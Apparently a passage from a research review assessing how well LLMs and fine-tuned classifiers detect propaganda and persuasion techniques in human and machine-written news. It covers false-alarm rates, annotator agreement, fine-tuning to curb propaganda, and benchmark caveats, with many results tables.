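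Most of GPT-4's errors were false alarms. When it looked for exaggeration or minimisation without a worked example, its recall was 0.53 and its precision was 0.04. Jose and Greenstadt ask whether some of the apparent false alarms were real propaganda techniques that the annotators missed.

### Newer models on the same sentences

ProBel, the corpus that Kmainasi and colleagues released in August 2026, allows a more even comparison because GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several trained detectors all labelled the same 3,993 English test sentences. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the table gives each model's better result from two prompts. "Simple rule" means giving every sentence the most common label or, for spans, marking the whole sentence.

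| Task | Simple rule | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fine-tuned BERT | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any device in the sentence? | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Which devices? | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Find and name spans | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The first row averages the F1 for sentences with a device and the F1 for sentences without one. It therefore cannot be compared with the 0.61 from 2019, which is the F1 for sentences with a device only.

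BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, yet after training on ProBel it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and Gemini on every task. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because GPT-5 and Gemini had to answer all the tasks in one reply, while the smaller open models had a separate prompt for each task. When the researchers gave the combined prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, one of those open models, its yes-or-no score fell from 0.68 to 0.62 and its span score from 0.11 to 0.07.

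Another part of the gap probably arises because the trained detectors have learned the annotators' habits. Training on one set of articles does not carry over well to another, even within one project. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a yes-or-no detector on the older, smaller part of their English data, and it scored 0.64 on the older test set and 0.58 on the new one. After training on the enlarged data, it scored 0.71 on the new test set but only 0.59 on the older one. A model trained on several tasks and both languages together did better on both sets, scoring 0.74 on the new one and 0.69 on the older one.

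That model still failed on rare techniques. In English, its F1 was 0.44 for loaded language, 0.12 for appeal to fear and zero for causal oversimplification. It also scored zero on ten of the eleven techniques that appear fewer than twenty times in the test set. An auditor using it would get a rough count of loaded language and almost no information about rarer techniques.

### Language models flag too much

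Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Council of LLMs*, examined the false alarms more closely. They took 200 sentences from the PTC and 200 tweets from a corpus of posts by journalists at politically biased outlets. Human annotators had labelled half of each sample as containing a propaganda technique. Six models labelled every text using written definitions, and a text counted as propaganda if the model named any technique. The researchers averaged the results of three runs.

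They then tested whether the models did better in groups. The three OpenAI models formed one group and the three open-weight models another. Each model read its whole group's labels and reasons, without knowing which model wrote which, and then gave a final answer. The table shows each model's F1, averaged over texts with and without a device.

| Model | News, alone | News, after reading the group's labels | Tweets, alone | Tweets, after reading the group's labels |
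|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On news, GPT-4o found 94% of the sentences with a device but also flagged 45% of those without one. For o3, the figures were 96% and 55%. False alarms would matter more in ordinary news, where devices are rarer than in this sample, which is half propaganda. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on the 2019 PTC test set, where 24% of sentences contain a device, it would flag 57% of all sentences. Its precision would fall from 0.68 to 0.40, and its F1 for sentences with a device would be about 0.56, compared with 0.61 for the 2019 network. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 100 news sentences without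 a device.

Pooling never beat the best single model in a group. It helped o3 and QwQ-32B, the weakest models, and made the others worse. Sharma and colleagues explain that the final answer depends on the quality of the labels being pooled. The models also shared a bias, which pooling cannot cancel. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on news rose from 45% to 57% after it read the other labels.

Loaded language was the most common label in the false alarms. The OpenAI models also overused the labels for name calling and doubt, while the open-weight models often added causal oversimplification and exaggeration. On tweets, capital letters and punchy phrasing seem to have triggered the slogan label. Stähelin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tweets about the war in Ukraine. Before fine-tuning, their four models often classed plain reports containing words such as "Nazi" or "genocide" as propaganda.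 Fine-tuning sharply reduced these errors.

The prompt can change the number of flags as much as the choice of model does. In the article-labelling test by Creanga and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.71 when it only listed the techniques. When it also had to explain each one, recall rose to 0.95 and precision fell to 0.37. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of flags to human labels, so GPT-4.1 reported 1.3 times as many techniques as the annotators with the first prompt and 2.6 times as many with the second. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reported 0.6 times as many as the annotators. All three set-ups had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.61, so detectors with similar F1 scores can flag very different numbers of techniques.

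Human labels improved the results in *Council of LLMs*. Two annotators and a consolidator had labeled the tweets, and Sharma and colleagues replaced some of these people with models. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.76 on its own and 0.84 when it made the final decision after reading both annotators' labels. When GPT-4.1 replaced one of the two annotators, the F1 was 0.79.

These gains are partly an artifact of the test, because GPT-4o was given the opinions of the same annotators who, with their consolidator, produced the reference labels. A fairer test would score the combination against labels from a separate team.

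### Are some false alarms devices that people missed?

Sharma and colleagues read the models' explanations for their false alarms and sorted them into three groups. In one group, which they call defensible divergences, the model's label is a reasonable alternative to the human one. For example, a model labelled the sentence "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as doubt because the question implies scepticism. The annotators had marked no device there, but many readers would hear the sarcasm.

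In other cases, the model applied a definition too literally. One sentence described a firearms expert who questioned the lack of flashes from a gunman's window, and the model labelled it as both appeal to authority and doubt. The remaining reasons were unconvincing. For example, one model labelled an offer of free updates from the website Freedom Outpost as loaded language because "freedom" has positive associations.

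The researchers give examples of each group but do not count the false alarms in each, so the share that is defensible is unknown. Their judgement also depended on the model's explanation, and a fluent explanation can make a weak label look reasonable.

In *Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models*, Sabol and Horák (2025) had two open-weight models, GPT OSS 120b and DeepSeek R1, mark manipulative devices in Czech newspaper paragraphs. Two people then judged whether the models' spans, and spans that human annotators had marked earlier, fit the definitions of the devices. The study's list of devices differs from the PTC's and includes blaming, demonisation and unsupported claims. The table shows the share of spans that the raters accepted.

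| Device | Human spans | GPT OSS spans | DeepSeek R1 spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear-mongering | 95% | 91% | 75% |
| Labelling | 83% | 79% | 68% |
| Demonisation | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Emotions | 75% | 82% | 74% |
| Unsupported claims | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| All eleven devices | 86% | 83% | 65% |

GPT OSS did almost as well as the original annotators. DeepSeek scored lower, partly because it sometimes altered the text it was supposed to copy, and the raters rejected the result.

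An ordinary test would count the spans that only a model marked as false alarms. For GPT OSS, these make up 91 of 385 spans, or 24%. Sabol and Horák do not report how many of these 91 the raters accepted, but their totals allow an estimate. The raters rejected 17% of all GPT OSS judgements. Even if every rejection fell on these 91 spans, the raters would still have accepted more than a quarter of them. If the raters rejected the model's spans that overlapped with an annotator's as often as they rejected the annotators' own, they accepted about three-quarters of the 91. Both figures assume that the study counted spans the same way in both sets of results.

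This outcome is more likely with the Czech corpus because its annotators labelled whole articles and usually marked just one example of a device as evidence, deliberately leaving many others unmarked. PTC annotators had to mark every case, so there are fewer unmarked cases for a model to find. Given their low agreement, they probably still missed some.

The Czech raters also knew which spans came from a model, because the editing tool showed human spans in yellow, model spans in blue and overlaps in red. They often disagreed with each other, with kappa for GPT OSS spans ranging from 0.23 for opinion to 0.58 for fear-mongering. Raters would give a firmer answer for the PTC if they judged a random mix of human and model spans, all shown in one colour. Including some unmarked sentences would show how readily the raters accept whatever they are given.

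## What happens when news-trained detectors read model-written articles?

News-trained detectors can tell a model's one-sided articles from its neutral ones almost as well as people can, but their counts of individual techniques are less reliable. In *When Agents Persuade* (March 2026), Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt of New York University compared a detector's counts with people's counts on articles by one model. Agreement was good for loaded language, moderate for appeals to fear, and poor for doubt. The study is the most direct test so far because people checked the detectors on model-written text. The team trained its own detectors because prompted language models had done poorly in the earlier comparison by Jose and Greenstadt.

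### An article detector and six sentence classifiers

The article detector decides whether a whole article is propaganda. The researchers fine-tuned it from RoBERTa-large on articles from the PTC and from QProp, which gives each article its outlet's label. Because outlet labels are noisy, they relabelled 500 QProp articles by hand, 250 from propagandistic outlets and 250 from other outlets. Two of the researchers and a colleague judged the articles blind. One annotator read all 500 and the other two read 250 each. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 for one pair and 0.60 for the other, and rose to 0.87 and 0.84 after the annotators discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again.

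The researchers kept the 481 articles on which two annotators agreed, and only 135 of those were propaganda. We can use these numbers to calculate the minimum noise in QProp's outlet labels. The annotators judged at least 96 of the 250 articles from propagandistic outlets (38%) not to be propaganda, since at most 135 were judged to be propaganda and 19 were discarded.

| Source of training articles | Propaganda | Not propaganda |
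|---|---|---|
| PTC | 350 | 13 |
| QProp, relabelled | 135 | 346 |
| Total | 485 | 359 |

The article detector reached an F1 of 0.98 on its test set, but most of the propaganda articles came from PTC and nearly all the clean ones came from QProp. A program that labeled articles by corpus alone would classify 696 of the 844 articles correctly, or 82%. The detector did better than that, so it must have learned more than the difference between the corpora. Differences in formatting or subject could still have helped it.

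The two corpora also seem to use different standards for labeling an article as propaganda. The number of propaganda articles from the PTC fell from 357 to 350 when the researchers cut the list of techniques to six. This suggests that a PTC article counted as propaganda if it contained any of the listed techniques, so a single loaded word could be enough. In QProp, the annotators judged each article as a whole.

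The technique detector consists of six more RoBERTa-large classifiers, one each for loaded language, name calling, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. These techniques account for 75% of the PTC's labels. Each classifier processes one sentence at a time and flags it if the estimated probability of the technique is at least 0.90. The researchers left out repetition because it often spans several sentences. They did not test false dilemmas, which are much rarer in the PTC.

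The six classifiers had an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.30 for an earlier version that marked exact phrases. Much of this gain probably comes from no longer having to mark exact phrases, which is harder. The way the researchers calculated the scores may also have raised them. For name calling, the F1 of 0.84 is lower than both the precision (0.86) and the recall (0.85). A single class can't have an F1 lower than both, so the scores appear to be averages over sentences with the technique and sentences without it.

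F1 also depends on the mix of sentences in the test set. To balance the data, the researchers discarded many sentences without a technique, but the paper does not give the test set's mix. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of appeals to fear and wrongly flags 20% of other sentences. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its precision and F1 would be 0.80. In the PTC as a whole, where fewer than 2% of sentences contain an appeal to fear, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. So an F1 of 0.82 does not show that most flags in an ordinary article are correct.

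### Propaganda and neutral articles from three models

To find subjects for the models to write about, the researchers ran the article detector on QProp's test articles and replaced the outlet labels with the detector's. They then chose 553 articles that it classed as propaganda and 447 that it did not. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reduced each article to a thesis of about one sentence. One thesis was that disagreements over customs were making the Brexit negotiations uncertain, and another was that Bahrain would welcome more workers from the Philippines.

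OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral Small 3 wrote news articles from these theses. In the propaganda condition, each model was told to write an extreme and urgent article that left out opposing views. In the neutral condition, it was told to write a balanced article and remove loaded or emotionally charged wording.

These conditions are two extremes. The neutral articles show how well a model avoids propaganda techniques when told to, which may differ from how it writes when nobody mentions style. A resident who asks a chat model about a parking charge usually gives neither kind of instruction. The study did not test ordinary requests like this, so it cannot show how often the models use these techniques by default.

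### How well did the detectors agree with people?

The researchers sampled 200 articles written by Llama 3.1, 85 of which the article detector had classed as propaganda. The three annotators who had relabelled QProp read the articles without seeing the detector's labels. Annotator A read all 200, and annotators B and C read 100 each.

Annotator A's kappa on whether an article was propaganda was 0.85 with B and 0.81 with C. The detector's kappa was 0.86 with A, 0.97 with B and 0.91 with C, so its agreement with the annotators was at least as high as their agreement with each other. It flagged 13 articles that A considered clean and missed none that A considered propaganda. Measured against B's and C's labels, it raised three false alarms and missed two articles.

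This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the models wrote the articles to be either extreme or neutral. The annotators also supplied more than half of the detector's training labels, so some of the agreement may come from their shared view of what counts as propaganda. Annotators from another team would give a more independent check.

For techniques, the annotators marked phrases, and the researchers compared the number of each technique per article. They sorted the counts into five bins: 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more. They then used a weighted kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

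weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

The table shows the range of results across annotators.

| Device | Annotators with each other | Detector with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
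| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The detector agreed with the annotators on loaded language about as well as a second person did. It fell furthest below human agreement on appeal to fear. The annotators agreed with each other more consistently on that technique than on any other, so an unclear definition cannot explain the detector's lower score. The annotators agreed poorly on doubt, and the researchers dropped it from their main comparisons.

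The kappas may make the detector look better at counting than it is. In an invented sample, half the articles are neutral and half are propaganda. People find zero or one loaded phrase in each neutral article, and three or four in each propaganda article. A detector recognises the two kinds of article but guesses at random between zero and one for neutral articles, and between three and four for propaganda. The observed mean squared difference is 0.5, compared with 5 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is 0.90, even though the detector can't tell which of two propaganda articles has more loaded phrases.

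The "4 or more" bin also hides differences, since articles with five and fifteen loaded phrases would both fall into it. The researchers chose this limit because the 95th percentile of the counts was about four. In a later experiment, however, the technique detector found an average of 24.1 devices in Llama's propaganda articles, or nearly five for each of the five remaining techniques. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the detector counts many more devices than the annotators did. The paper does not report the average human count, so readers cannot check this.

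It also says that the detector "can reliably catch 68% of all annotated propaganda instances" in the PTC. This figure seems to be the share of PTC labels that belong to the five remaining techniques, not the detector's recall, since the six techniques supply 75% of the labels and doubt supplies about 7.5%. The detector misses some cases of the other five, so it must catch less than 68% of all instances.

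### Which articles and techniques did the detectors flag?

The article detector flagged nearly all the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and about three-quarters of those by Llama 3.1.

| Model | Propaganda articles flagged | Neutral articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 14.4% (80 of 553) |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% (49 of 200) |

The neutral articles that the detector flagged contained few propaganda devices. Llama's flagged neutral articles averaged 2.6, compared with 2.2 in its unflagged neutral articles and 24.1 in its propaganda articles. Mistral's neutral articles averaged 2.6 when flagged and 2.1 when not, a difference that could easily be chance. Something else in the text, perhaps its subject or the way it presented the thesis, must have contributed to the flags.

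The theses may partly explain why the detector flagged 14.4% of Llama's neutral articles. There are 553 of these articles, the same as the number of theses taken from articles that the detector had classed as propaganda. If Llama wrote its neutral articles from those theses, some may repeat a one-sided claim, so the 14.4% is not a reliable estimate of how often the detector flags neutral prose by mistake. A later section covers how to correct such a figure.

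The researchers then compared the models' propaganda with human-written articles that the detector had classed as propaganda. Where the table has no number, the paper reports only the direction of the difference.

| Device | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 4 times the human rate | No clear difference | 2 times |
| Flag-waving | 3 times | Higher | Higher |
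| Loaded language | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Name calling | About the same | About a third | About half |

In the neutral condition, all three models used less loaded language, name calling and exaggeration than human writers of non-propaganda articles did. There was no clear difference in appeals to fear, but Llama and Mistral still used more flag-waving than the human writers did.

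GPT-4o was instructed to be extreme and urgent, while the journalists were writing ordinary articles for their outlets, so the fourfold gap in their use of fear doesn't show that GPT-4o is generally more alarmist than partisan journalists. A fairer comparison would give human writers the same theses and instructions. The rates are also averages per article, so any difference in length between the models' articles and the human ones would affect them.

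The fourfold figure also depends on the classifier for appeal to fear, which agreed only moderately with people on Llama's articles. Nobody labelled techniques in GPT-4o's articles by hand. If GPT-4o often uses dramatic phrases that the classifier mistakes for appeals to fear, the true ratio could be much lower.

The comparisons of techniques also seem to use far fewer articles than one would expect from 1,000 theses. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every article in one group with every article in the other. Its statistic, U, counts the pairs in which the article from a chosen group has more of the technique, with ties counted as half. For loaded language in GPT-4o's propaganda and neutral articles, U is exactly 10,000, and several other values are just below that. These values fit two groups of 100 articles, which make 10,000 pairs. If the groups were that size,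 every propaganda article by GPT-4o contained more flagged loaded language than every neutral one.

The Mann-Whitney U for appeals to fear in human and GPT-4o propaganda is 1,765.5. With 100 articles in each group, this means the GPT-4o article had more flagged appeals to fear than the human article in about 82% of pairs, counting ties as half. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The size of the ratio is less certain because the paper gives no margin of error for it.

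### Harmless sentences that the detector flagged

The researchers also read a selection of flagged sentences and found several kinds of false alarm:

- The loaded-language classifier flagged a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing" at their lowest level for years. The word is vivid, but it is a common way to describe a weak market.
- The flag-waving classifier reacted to "our state" in a message from someone praying after an earthquake. The message did not use group feeling to promote an idea.
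- The name-calling classifier flagged a report that football fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". The insult came from the fans, and the reporter only passed it on.
- The appeal-to-fear classifier flagged a factual sentence about people wondering when the next major earthquake would hit the west coast.

In each case, the classifier reacted to words or subjects that often accompany the technique in the PTC. Recognising the technique itself can require reading more than one sentence. For example, the conclusion that an appeal to fear supports may be in another paragraph. One of the paper's own examples of an appeal to fear, a sentence that begins "As the world watches in horror", contains no conclusion.

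These errors would affect some audits more than others. A chat model that answers questions about earthquakes, crime or disease has to mention frightening facts, so it could get a high score for appeals to fear while giving accurate advice. The paper does not count each kind of error, so an auditor cannot subtract them from the results. Labelling a sample of neutral articles sentence by sentence would show how common each kind is.

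The doubt classifier mostly flagged questions, such as "Did they even really deploy the thing?", which helps explain its poor agreement with people. Chat models often end an answer by asking whether the user wants more help, and a detector that associates questions with doubt could flag many of those endings.

### Using the detector to measure fine-tuning

Jose and colleagues also used their detectors to test whether further training could stop a model from writing propaganda. They first tried a standing instruction telling GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda. When a user asked for propaganda, the detector still flagged 99% of the articles.

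They therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of articles with the same thesis. One article in each pair was propaganda and the other was not. The researchers compared three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred article, and never shows it the rejected one.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred article more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model.
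- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation with a penalty in a single stage. If the model gives an article probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). The penalty shrinks as the preferred article's odds rise relative to those of the rejected one.

Each fine-tuned model then received 250 new theses and a request for propaganda whose wording had not appeared in its training data.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Devices per article |
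|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods greatly reduced both measures, but the two measures can rank the models differently. The detector flagged twice as many articles from the DPO model as from the SFT model, even though the DPO articles contained slightly fewer propaganda techniques. An auditor who reported only the share of articles flagged as propaganda would therefore rank SFT well ahead of DPO.

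The detector's labels were also used to build the training data. It classified each of the 1,000 human-written articles as propaganda or not, and that label determined whether the article became the preferred or the rejected half of its pair. Llama wrote the other half. If the detector mislabeled dramatic but fair reporting as propaganda, the fine-tuned model would learn to avoid that style, and the same detector would then count the change as an improvement.

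The preferred articles included 447 by people and 553 by Llama, and the rejected ones included 553 by people and 447 by Llama, so the model could not learn the preference simply by distinguishing human prose from its own. But the paper does not mention removing the 80 neutral Llama articles that the detector flagged, so the preferred set may have included them.

A human check supports the main result for ORPO. Two annotators read 50 of its articles without seeing the detector's labels. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were. If 10% of ORPO's articles were propaganda, a random sample of 50 would contain about five on average, and only about 3% of such samples would contain one or none. So some of the detector's remaining flags were probably false alarms.

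The researchers report no such check for the SFT and DPO articles. The annotators judged only whether the ORPO articles were propaganda, so the evidence for the fall from 24.1 to 1.8 devices still comes only from the technique detector. The researchers also did not test whether the fine-tuned models can still write a fair but persuasive letter. This matters because a model that answered every request with a bland news report would score very well on both measures.

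A similar problem arises in a system that edits machine-written news. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) uses a RoBERTa classifier, trained on news sentences with human bias labels, to highlight possibly biased sentences in GPT-4o's articles. Other models then rewrite those sentences, and the same classifier scores the rewrites. Its estimated probability of bias falls by 82% to 92%, depending on the rewriting method. Ghosh and colleagues do not report a human check of the classifier on machine-written articles. A rewrite that replaced the words that raise the score, but kept a slanted argument, could produce the same drop.

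### Would training on machine-written propaganda help?

A detector might do better on model output if its training examples also came from models. Liu and colleagues tested this with the synthetic articles in which GPT-4 had inserted chosen techniques. They trained the 2019 multi-granularity network and fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion parameters. The table shows both models' macro F1 for naming techniques. The small training sets had about 55 articles each, and the full synthetic sets had several hundred.

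| Detector and training set | Machine-written war news | Machine-written political news | Human-written PTC articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 network, small set | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Llama 7B, small set | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2019 network, full set | 0.59 | 0.46 | Not available |
| Llama 7B, full set | 0.61 | 0.45 | Not available |

Detectors scored about 0.6 on machine-written war news and 0.2 on human-written news, mostly because the machine-written part of the collection provided more training examples of the same kind. The human-written part had only 79 articles, too few for a large training set. With about 55 training articles, the scores on human and machine text were similar. The results therefore do not establish that propaganda techniques are easier to find in machine-written text.

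In a further experiment, human-written training examples improved detection in machine-written articles, but less than machine-written examples did. When Liu and colleagues added a small set of human-written PTC articles to the small set of war news used to train the 2019 network, the network's F1 on machine-written war news rose from 0.14 to 0.23. Adding an equally small set of machine-written political articles instead raised it to 0.28. The political articles may have helped more because the same model wrote both them and the war news, with similar instructions.

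Training on machine-written examples also helped the network a little with human-written text. Its F1 on the PTC articles rose from 0.21 to 0.27 after extra training on all the synthetic war news, and to 0.30 with the political news instead. These scores are still low, and the scores on synthetic articles are uncertain because their reference labels may be incomplete.

PropaNews is an older collection with a similar name but a different purpose. Huang and McKeown (2022) built it in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* by having a language model replace an important sentence in genuine news articles with a false one. The collection has 2,256 articles, half of them altered. Among the altered articles, 30% also contain an inserted appeal to authority, 30% also contain inserted loaded language, and 40% contain only false information.

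Huang and McKeown used PropaNews to train detectors of false news, which they tested on human-written articles from fact-checking sites. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article above a random real one. For RoBERTa on PolitiFact articles, the AUC was 65% when the training data included the inserted propaganda techniques and 62% when it did not. On Snopes articles, the figures were 53% and just under 53%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs (about four percentage points), and the test measured how well the detectors identified false news, not propaganda techniques.

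The labels for the inserted techniques would also need checking before anyone trained a detector on them. In one example, the model adds "deadly" to a sentence about clashes in Cairo, and the researchers treat the word as loaded language. Another version of the same passage reports at least three deaths. If that is correct, "deadly" is a plain description. People had checked that the replaced sentences were false, but this does not show whether an inserted word fits the definition of a technique.

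Research on fake news also shows a risk in adding machine-written propaganda to a detector's training data. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) found that detectors trained only on human-written real and fake articles worked almost as well on machine-written ones. But when all the real training articles were machine-written and all the fake ones were human-written, the detector caught only 4% of machine-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat machine style as a sign that an article was real. When a third of the fake training articles were machine-written, it caught 98%.

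The shortcut can also work the other way. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained detectors on fake articles written by people and by ChatGPT, but on real articles written only by people. The detectors often classed true articles as fake after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. A technique detector could make the same mistake if its machine-written training examples were all propaganda. Adding neutral machine-written articles with human-checked labels would reduce the risk.

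### Newer models and real campaigns

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Mistral Small 3 from January 2025. No published study appears to have repeated the full test (news-trained detectors and a human check of their output) on newer models. The next section discusses *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), which tests LLM judges on machine-written persuasion.

Newer models also differ in how often they comply with such requests. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to answer claims with whataboutism, personal attacks or red herrings, and collected 23,990 responses. Two smaller language models judged the responses, and no human checked their judgments. The table shows how often each model refused, how often it named the fallacy while using it, and how often its response contained any fallacy.

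| Model | Refused | Named the fallacy | Any fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 33% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19% | 99.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31% | 99.9% |

These differences would complicate an audit. GPT-5.5 used a fallacy in 48% of all responses, but in nearly every response that was not a refusal. An audit that excluded refusals would therefore give it about the same rate as Grok, while one that included them would give it about half that rate. Jose and colleagues had a similar problem. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused their request for propaganda, so their results cover only models that complied.

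A sentence classifier would also flag a fallacy presented as a named example, without accounting for the label next to it. Claude Opus 4.7 named the fallacy in nearly all the responses that contained one, so an auditor would need to record such responses separately from those that use a fallacy to persuade.

Articles from real influence campaigns could provide a more realistic test than articles written for an experiment. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that French officials and a security company had linked to a pro-Russian operation. On 50 of the sites, they found traces of instructions to a language model. One published article included the model's checklist, which listed condemning President Macron and presenting Vladimir Putin positively as completed tasks.

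Icard and colleagues compared these articles with human-written French press articles from the same twelve months. They measured vagueness, opinion, sentiment and the use of quotations, but did not run a propaganda technique classifier. The campaign's articles were vaguer and more negative. In the average campaign article, 11% of sentences were quoted, compared with 32% in the press.

That gap in quotations could distort a comparison of techniques. A detector that counts a quoted insult as the journalist's own has more chances to make this mistake in the press articles, so the campaign could look less manipulative by comparison. To avoid this, an auditor could have people label a sample from each collection and record whether each technique appears inside a quotation.

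## Can a model find these devices in machine-written text, including its own drafts?

General language models recognise most openly persuasive text by other models, but they miss far more of it when the writer tones down the wording. No published study appears to have tested directly whether a model flags fewer propaganda devices in its own drafts than in text it didn't write. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (January 2026) offers indirect evidence, because the four models that judged the texts also wrote them.

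### Four models as writers and judges

The researchers took human writing from three sources: news paragraphs from the SemEval-2023 corpus, posts on X by diplomats and public authorities, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They drew 500 English texts labelled persuasive and 500 labelled non-persuasive from each source. They also drew samples of about the same size in five other languages from the news corpus.

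GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B then each paraphrased every persuasive text, rewrote it to be more persuasive, rewrote it to make the persuasion less obvious, and wrote a new text from a one-sentence factual summary. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts.

As judges, the models received a definition of persuasion and six broad categories, such as attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, but no labelled examples. They answered yes or no to whether each text was persuasive, and were told to answer no when unsure. They did not have to name the devices in a text, so a judge could correctly answer yes to the Mill Street draft without noticing its false dilemma.

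The table gives F1 on the English news sample, averaged over the four writing models.

| Judge | Human-written | Paraphrase | Subtle rewrite | Intensified rewrite | Written from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

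Averaged across the three English samples, F1 was less than 1% lower on paraphrased text than on human text. It was 5% higher on intensified rewrites, 10% higher on texts written from a summary, and 20% lower on subtle rewrites. The other five languages followed the same pattern.

The wording of the rewrites helps explain the difference. GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle rewrites used "might" and plain declarative sentences more often than the human originals did, and addressed the reader as "you" less often. Its intensified rewrites used more comparatives and superlatives than the originals. The judges did well only when such surface cues were plentiful.

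Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable answers. Two annotators checked 400 of the machine-written English texts, and almost 98% met the persuasion criteria. But a text counted as persuasive if it fit any of six categories, one of which covers any claim supported by an explanation or an appeal. A calm argument for keeping the parking charge would qualify. A judge that answers no to such an argument departs from the study's definition, but it has not necessarily missed a propaganda device.

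### False alarms behind the F1 scores

Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.67. Several of the judges' scores were close to that, including all four on human writing from ChangeMyView, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.67.

The non-persuasive half consisted of the same human-written texts in every test, and the researchers reused each judge's answers to them. The study therefore did not measure how often the judges wrongly flag neutral machine-written text as persuasive, which an auditor of a chat model would most need to know. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt did include neutral machine-written articles in their test of news-trained detectors.

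This arrangement also ties authorship to the label, because every machine-written text in the test was persuasive. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell GPT-4.1 Mini's persuasive texts from human ones by grammar and vocabulary alone. Accuracy was about 75% for paraphrases, 85% for subtle rewrites and 97% for texts written from a summary. A detector trained on Persuaficial could therefore score well by recognising machine prose. The four judges had no such training, and they often labelled the subtle rewrites non-persuasive, even though these are easier to recognise as machine prose than paraphrases. So the judges were probably not just reacting to machine style.

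The fixed half has one advantage, which is that it allows an estimate of the false alarms on human text. If r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then on balanced data:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

GPT-4.1 Mini had the same F1, 0.8969, on news texts written from a summary by each of three of the four writing models. The match would make sense if the judge flagged all 500 persuasive texts each time (r = 1). In that case f must be 0.23, or 115 false alarms among the 500 human texts labelled non-persuasive. The other judges' scores repeat in the same way. Putting each judge's f into the formula gives its recall in the other tests on the news sample.

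| Judge | Non-persuasive human texts flagged | Persuasive human texts flagged | Subtle rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

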